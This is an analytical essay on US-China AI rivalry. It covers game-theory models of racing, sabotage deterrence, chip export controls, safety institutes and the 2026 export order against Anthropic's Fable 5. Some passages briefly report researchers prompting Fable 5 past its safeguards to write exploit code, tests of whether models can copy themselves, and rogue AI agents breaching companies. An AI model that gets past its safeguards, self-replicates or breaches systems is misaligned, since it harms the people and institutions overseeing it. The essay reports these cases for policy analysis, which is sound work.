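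Other evidence points towards rivalry. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology while warning of "unprecedented risks". Abiri thinks Beijing has its own version of the Regulation Sacrifice. When China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and controls on political content. He concedes that the evidence is circumstantial because outsiders cannot see how the government makes decisions. The same secrecy weakens the case against rivalry, since a government with a secret AGI project would not mention it in a published plan. The sceptical accounts are also not independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", co-wrote the paper on which Transformer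 based much of its article.

Aschenbrenner predicted that China's leaders would "wake up" to AGI as AI revenue soared and AI began to automate software engineering; he did not claim that China was already racing in 2024. AI coding agents now have a crucial role in building AI, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This counts somewhat against his prediction, though China's leaders could still change course. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws, to selected partners. Anthropic reports that a Chinese analyst then wrote that his country was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

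AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between many people building AI fast and a situation in which going fast is each one's best move. Only the second justifies hurrying, and two countries that are both hurrying may not be in it. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points. Racing then makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be more than a quarter as bad as losing control (0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25). If China speeds up in response, so that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by only 5 points, a Chinese lead would have to be as bad as losing control.

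Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect a comfortable American lead to make loss of control less likely, so they would reject the assumption that racing makes it more likely. If they are right, there is no trade-off between staying ahead of China and keeping AI under control. The online essay *China won't win the AI race* instead questions how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. It allows that a rather "sloppy" argument for racing can be made with carefully chosen numbers and no prospect of coordination, but says that anyone who accepts it should regret it and look for a way out. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligent systems that escaped human control might dominate everyone, including the country that built them, in which case it would matter much less which country got there first.

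China's response depends partly on what Americans say. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to dominate them through AI, they have more reason to start the project that American officials fear. Rendall and colleagues advise Washington to avoid provoking such a race. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

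## When does fear of the technology outweigh fear of the rival?

If the United States hurries and China does the same, both countries take on more danger and neither gains a lead. Each government therefore has to guess what the other will do before it chooses. Nathan Sears argued that states compete when they fear each other more than the shared danger. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, can turn that claim into a threshold. The game below illustrates this with invented numbers, though several published models of AI competition have a similar structure.

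### A game for two countries

Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligent AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that lowers each country's score by *C*. Otherwise the racer gains *G* from winning and the other country loses *L* from falling behind. On average, the racer scores (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* and the country that held back scores −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pC*. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is *q*. Each is as likely to win as to lose, so when *G* and *L* are equal they cancel out and each country scores −*qC* on average.

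Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100.

| Danger | *p* | *q* | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
| High | 20% | 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

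When the danger is low, a country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4.5 instead of 0) or races (−10 instead of −14.5). Both therefore race and score −10, although each would score 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

When the danger is medium, a lone racer expects to lose 6.5, so a country has no reason to race if it is sure its rival won't, but it should race if it expects its rival to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer only by working together, and who each chase rabbits instead if they expect the others to leave. When the danger is high, a country should stay out of the race even if its rival races.

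Racing alone becomes worse than holding back when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *C*), here 10/110, or about 9%. Above that threshold, fear of the technology outweighs the attraction of winning. It outweighs fear of the rival only when the extra danger from a second racer, (*q* − *p*)*C*, exceeds the expected loss from being left behind, (1 − *p*)*L*. In the medium case, the extra danger is 5 and the expected loss is 8.5, so fear of the rival is greater. In the high case, they are 10 and 8, so fear of the technology is greater.

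A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same first threshold. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make an agreement possible. The post was a reply to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who thought the chance would have to be well above 50%. Ash's figure would be about right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

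Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers in which median estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome roughly that bad. The experts therefore fall on both sides of the 9% line, and they were estimating the danger from AI in general, not from one country racing alone.

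The cost of a catastrophe, *C*, depends partly on values. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). For someone who puts *C* that high, the threshold is close to zero. The test went ahead after calculations indicated the chance of ignition was very small.

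### A bigger prize, the same danger

If *G* and *L* both double to 20 and the chances of catastrophe stay at their medium values, a lone racer expects to gain 2 instead of losing 6.5. The threshold rises to about 17%, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, although the technology is just as dangerous as before. Race framing can have this effect even on officials who fully accept the danger, because it raises their estimate of what they would win or lose.

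Katzke and Futerman would object that the prize and the danger cannot change independently. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner assumes, only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, and that this speed would leave its makers the least time to work out how to control it. In the game, if doubling the prize also raised *p* from 15% to 17%, a lone racer would expect to lose 0.4, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

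Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers in a race. Tight secrecy could make a pre-emptive attack on the project more likely, because a rival that could not steal the research would have more reason to strike. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate its size. It also leaves open how likely loss of control is, so someone who puts the probability at 2% could accept most of the reasoning and still want to race.

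They also reply to Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity's existence is logically a threat to every nation's, so states that neglect it fail by their own standards. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control. Racing halves the chance of disaster, so a government that cared only about its own survival would race without inconsistency. But if inspections brought the American estimate for China below 10%, the same government would hold back.

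### When one government is not worried

A country that sees medium danger will still race if its rival sees low danger. It knows that its rival will race regardless, and it would rather lose 20 than 23.5. Persuading one government of the danger is therefore not enough unless that government sees the danger as high. Otherwise, both must be persuaded, and each must know that the other is. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) concludes that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Nuclear history supports this to some extent, since the superpowers agreed on the Nonproliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. Hatz cites the argument that the major powers do not yet have an equivalent shared understanding of AI.

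Two governments can both be worried and still race. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. A state that arms for its own protection makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in response, even if nobody wants a war. The dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. This problem is acute for AI, because a government that wants a lead only to avoid being dominated would be building what it would need to dominate others. Its rival can see the data centres but has to guess the motive.

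In the medium case, holding back leaves a country 3.5 worse off than racing if its rival races, but 6.5 better off if its rival holds back. Holding back is therefore the better bet if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 3.5/(3.5 + 6.5), or 35%. If the danger is only just past the first threshold, at 10% for one racer and 15% for two, that chance must be above 80%.

Fear of losing also raises the trust needed to hold back. Suppose a government takes the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" literally and sets *L* at 100, the same as a catastrophe. With the medium chances, a lone racer still expects to lose 6.5, so the game remains a stag hunt. But holding back while the rival races would now be 44 worse than racing too, so the government would need to be about 87% sure that its rival would hold back.

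### What verification adds

Inspections, satellite images and whistleblower reports change how confident each government is that the other will restrain itself, but not the scores in the game. In a stag hunt, that confidence may be all that is missing, and the evidence need not be perfect. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country scores 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 2 and its rival 0. Restraint then has the higher expected score if the rival is more than about 11% likely to restrain.

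In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing even when it knows the rival is holding back, so inspection has to come with some penalty for cheating. Abraham and colleagues model a game that two countries play repeatedly until one develops AGI. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Mutual restraint can last if ordinary AI progress rewards patience and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because the first country to build AGI ends the game and can't be punished in later rounds.

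Katzke and Futerman borrow Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to build trust may also reveal enough to help a rival attack. They think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and because the economy does not yet depend on it. The first reason is fairly strong, although they concede that more efficient training methods could weaken it. The second is more doubtful, because the companies that sell AI to the public also plan to automate AI research, and an inspector would have to tell the two activities apart inside one company.

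Inspectors may learn how advanced a rival is, as well as whether it is complying. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modeled the effects of such information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, but those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, public information about capabilities was less risky than private information.

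### The country that is behind

The two countries in the game are equally capable, so it misses a problem that other models show when one country leads. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one country can be ahead, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a country that pauses may still win later. When the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins, their formulas imply that two equal countries can sustain a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time when both are careful, it will pause whatever the other does, because it gives up almost nothing by being cautious. The country behind will use the pause to catch up unless it thinks a catastrophe is nearly four times as bad as winning is good.

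Whether a country that is behind takes this risk also depends on how hostile it and its rival are to each other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled countries that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or if the country behind has little hope of winning, it waits. If hostility is high and the gap is small enough, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Greater hostility never reduced the danger in the model. In their example, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to match a new American weapon, but Russia might.

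*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same tendency in human players. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Laboratory volunteers are a weak guide to how governments behave, but this result agrees with the formal models.

These findings are evidence against the idea that any American lead makes the world safer. A lead large enough to make China give up might reduce the danger, but a smaller one, combined with rhetoric about dominance, would leave China hostile and close behind, which is when Stafford and colleagues expect a country to take the most risk.

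In the model, better safety research can also backfire. In the two-country game, if researchers cut the danger from medium to low, two countries that had trusted each other enough to hold back would both race, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 10%. Further improvements would reduce the danger from there, so this is a reason to combine safety research with an agreement, not to avoid the research.

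### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, offer a different way to discourage racing. They expect that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, and that each would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such threats might escalate, from cyberattacks to tampering with a rival's models to destroying data centres. It suggests that this situation may arise by default but that its stability is very uncertain.

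Suppose that in the game's low-danger case, a country that holds back can sabotage a lone racer's project and stop it half the time, with no other harm to anyone. The racer's expected gain falls from 4.5 to 2.25, which is still better than nothing. Among critics who made this point, Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues wrote that giving up a programme is about as bad for a country as losing it to an attack, so the threat of attack might not deter anyone.

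Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a determined racer would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, would push it towards safer ones. In the example, a penalty of more than 4.5 on top of the lost project would deter the racer.

Sabotage is more useful to the country that holds back. It cuts that country's expected loss from 14.5 to 7.25, below the 10 it would lose by racing too. The country could then hold back without trusting its rival at all.

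All this assumes that sabotage does not start a war. Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that any race for superintelligence would create the danger of mistaken attacks, whether or not governments adopted their proposals. To make such attacks less likely, they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, allow inspections and discuss red lines. They also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

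### What the game leaves out

The score of 0 for mutual restraint leaves out the medicines and economic growth that both countries would give up or postpone. If those were worth 7 to each, a country in the medium case would prefer racing alone (−6.5) to mutual restraint (−7), and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. The game also leaves out wars that might start during a race. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and including that risk would make racing less attractive.

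Real governments have more than two options. They can slow down without stopping, change course as evidence arrives, or trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

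The numbers are the least realistic part. No government has a figure for *p*, and two governments that read the same evidence could easily put it at 3% and 20%. AI also involves more than two players, and countries do not decide as single actors. A president may care most about the next election. A company that wins the race may keep much of the gain, while a catastrophe would harm the whole world, so companies can face a prisoner's dilemma with one another even when their governments do not.

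## Has the national-security argument ever constrained AI?

Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government that fears the technology cannot simply hold back, as it can in a game-theory model. It needs a legal power to stop those companies. Several of the available powers come from national security law. American officials have used them since 2022 to decide who may buy AI chips, and in June 2026 they issued an order that led a company to withdraw a model already in public use.

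Limits on a rival restrict who gets a technology, while limits on the technology itself apply to anyone who might build or release it, including the country's own companies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a measure would still have a purpose if the rival disappeared. A rule against selling chips to Chinese companies would lose its purpose, but a rule against releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks would still be needed because criminals could use the model.

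### Keeping chips from China

Since October 2022 American exporters have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The Commerce Department said that China could use such chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It did not argue that AI endangered everyone, and it gave Chinese laboratories no way to qualify for chips by making their models safer. By contrast, a country that accepted inspection could buy from the nuclear exporters who began meeting in 1975.

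The Trump administration has sometimes treated export controls on AI chips as something to trade. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Officials probably would not have made these deals if they had thought each shipment threatened the nation's survival.

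The controls also let Chinese companies rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Sellers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries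 if the seller reports the sale.

An American company in Malaysia can therefore use the chips to train any model, while a Chinese company must find a data centre with a licence even to train a harmless one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", which implies that somebody outside the bureau drafted this one.

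Supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic, say the controls allow more time for safety work. The controls seem to slow Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

But extra time protects people only if somebody uses it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might wait longer if he was not satisfied by January. This is roughly what Aschenbrenner hoped a leader would do with its lead, though on a small scale. However, the company made the choice itself, and nobody knows whether it would have done the same with a Chinese competitor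 a few weeks behind.

Opponents think the controls intensify the race by persuading Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold China back, which gives them a reason to build their own chip industry. In the models of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile country close behind is the most likely to cut corners, which lends this view some support. The diplomatic damage in November looked mild. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes friction over the chips alongside a brief hug and talk of stable relations. Controls could both slow Chinese laboratories and make Beijing less willing to agree to limits, but neither effect has been measured well.

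### The safety institutes change their names

Testing models for dangerous abilities can restrain the technology itself if the results affect what companies release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States created one soon afterwards. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

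The tests changed less than the new names might suggest. The British institute still gives models hacking exercises and checks whether their advice would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It also looks for signs that people could lose control of AI, for example by testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer. CAISI concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models. In one CAISI test, which Anthropic cites in its case for a lead, a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. The test found a real weakness, but it also served as a warning about a rival's product.

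Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or withhold one, and no published finding by either appears to have blocked or delayed a release by itself. But their work does lead to repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

Voluntary access is also easy to lose. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In June, the Trump administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Outsiders therefore had less information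 about the models just as officials were becoming more worried about hacking.

### Thirty days' notice

The worry began in April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Amodei had basically told Washington "he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

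Officials drafted an executive order in May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump withdrew the draft amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, so fear of falling behind seems to have cut the government's maximum testing time by two thirds.

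In the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government early access and work with it to choose which trusted partners get the model next. All of this is voluntary, and the same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. The testing provisions cover only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control.

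### The order against Fable 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to impose something much closer to licensing. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked hacking requests, and Mythos 5, for a few partners working on cyber defence, had fewer. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to keep both from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export.

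Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick, who a year earlier had objected to regulation in the name of security, had threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control powers for such a purpose. The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 to license exports of the most advanced models, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply.

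The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models and reported that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

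Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, also reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. The administration partly blamed the company's conduct, and a senior official said its "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

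On 26 June, Commerce let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while the more heavily guarded Fable 5 stayed offline. It lifted the controls on both on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified an emergency order.

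In this case, a national-security argument did constrain AI for 18 days, and it left a stricter filter in place. But Commerce had restricted only foreigners, and everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 throughout.

OpenAI got a milder version of the same treatment. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers whom the government had approved. It expected a wider release within weeks and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan objected that political appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents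 had breached several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By 10 September, more than a month later, it still had not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

### China's limits on hacking tools

Chinese officials were considering similar controls. In July they had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's best models, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes comments made in September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He began with the threat to China's political and ideological security, that is, to the Communist Party's rule. He also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive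 upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls covering 23 AI technologies. Companies would have to register specified exports in advance while officials completed the list, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. Like the American order, the draft governs what foreigners can get, so a Chinese company could still build such tools for customers at home.

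Some Chinese companies went further. Beijing-based Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. Tencent trained its Hy4 model only on defensive security work, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

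Both companies planned to publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. They could not choose their customers as OpenAI did, so they could withhold a dangerous ability only by leaving it out for everyone. Their cuts therefore limited the technology itself, although a user with the weights and enough hacking data could try to train the ability back in. The government's influence is uncertain because Moonshot announced its cuts within about a week of the draft controls but must have filtered the training data before then.

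### Does military thinking lower the standard?

Some critics of the AI industry expect security framing to make AI less safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from the premise that a safety test means little until people have decided how much risk they will accept. They hold up as a model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr recommended that nuclear power expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers aim for 1 in 100 million. He thought engineers should estimate the risk, while the public and its representatives decided whether to accept it.

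Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. In their account, these groups justify looser limits by citing a race with China and speculative extinction risks, and they use engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the rigour engineers expect. As a result, armed forces adopt AI systems that would fail the usual tests for military equipment, which gives an enemy weaknesses to exploit. Because military and civilian safety standards influence each other, the lower standard can spread to hospitals or power stations.

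An arms race does not always have this effect. Starr developed his limits during one, and he believed Truman was right to use the atomic bomb. Khlaaf and Myers West reasonably conclude that rivalry with China is no excuse for abandoning such limits now.

Their account fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic well, because officials used a security argument to punish a developer for restraint. O'Brien reports that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk for raising ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued.

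With the order against Fable 5, by contrast, officials demanded more protection than the developer or Stamos thought necessary. Security officials seem to demand more protection when foreigners could use an ability against the United States, and less when their own forces want to use it. Loss of control fits neither case, and the June order did not cover it.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing about who decides. The measurements of hacking ability are classified, and companies are writing much of the rest. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards. It would score how much new ability an attacker gains, across how many tasks, how easily the attacker could use it, and how easily others could find the method. These criteria are sensible, but the public has no say in how high a score is too high.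 Anthropic itself wants Congress to set up a transparent legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases.

The critics' argument is weakest where it treats extinction as a pretext for lower standards. Under Starr's limit, that danger would justify much stricter ones. If the median 5% chance of extinction in surveys of AI researchers were spread evenly over 50 years, each person would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that way each year, ten times Starr's upper bound. Khlaaf and Myers West would call the 5% guesswork, but even a tenth of it would put AI at the limit.

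## Are the United States and China treating advanced AI as a common danger?

Washington and Beijing each drew up their 2026 export controls and testing schemes independently. They have also been talking to each other about AI since 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents.

Talks between the United States and China are weak evidence that they see AI as a common danger, because rivals also talk to calm a trade dispute or to find out what the other side is doing. It would be better evidence if both governments said that AI itself threatens humanity. The best evidence would be one of them giving something up for that reason.

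### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories worried about both misuse and losing control of such models. They promised to study the risks together but left policy to each government. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release.

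Two weeks later President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting constructive, according to Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), but they issued no joint statement. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk, while the Chinese side seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. Officials did not meet again for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual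 Distrust*, called remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

Biden and Xi did reach one specific agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, but neither had to change anything to keep it, since the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and China was not known to be planning automated launches. The leaders also did not define control, so a president with only a few minutes to respond to a computer's warning would still formally meet the commitment. American officers were formally in control in the same way in 1979, when a training exercise showed up as a Soviet attack.

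The American position then changed. In February 2025, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described a narrower aim, a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). American media had reported a wider agenda that included autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems, but The Wire China noted that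 nobody had officially confirmed it.

Rivals can easily agree that terrorists and criminals are a danger, because the restrictions fall on others. The superpowers had a similar reason to cooperate on nuclear nonproliferation. But the surest way to keep a powerful AI model from terrorists and criminals is to withhold its weights, and leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Withholding weights would therefore require China to give up more than the United States.

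Over the summer, people in both countries explained the coming talks in terms of national advantage. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, called dialogue a form of self-preservation. She said it gave Washington a view of China's successes and failures, and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Her remarks gave Chinese officials who read them good reason to say little in the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing called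 the accusation groundless.

The dialogue nevertheless began that month in New York, during the two countries' eighth round of economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run those talks, also led the dialogue. In 2024, the American officials in charge had come from national security and diplomacy. Moving AI to the trade negotiators gives the issue to people who already meet often. It also makes AI easier to use in bargaining, as American officials have sometimes used chip controls.

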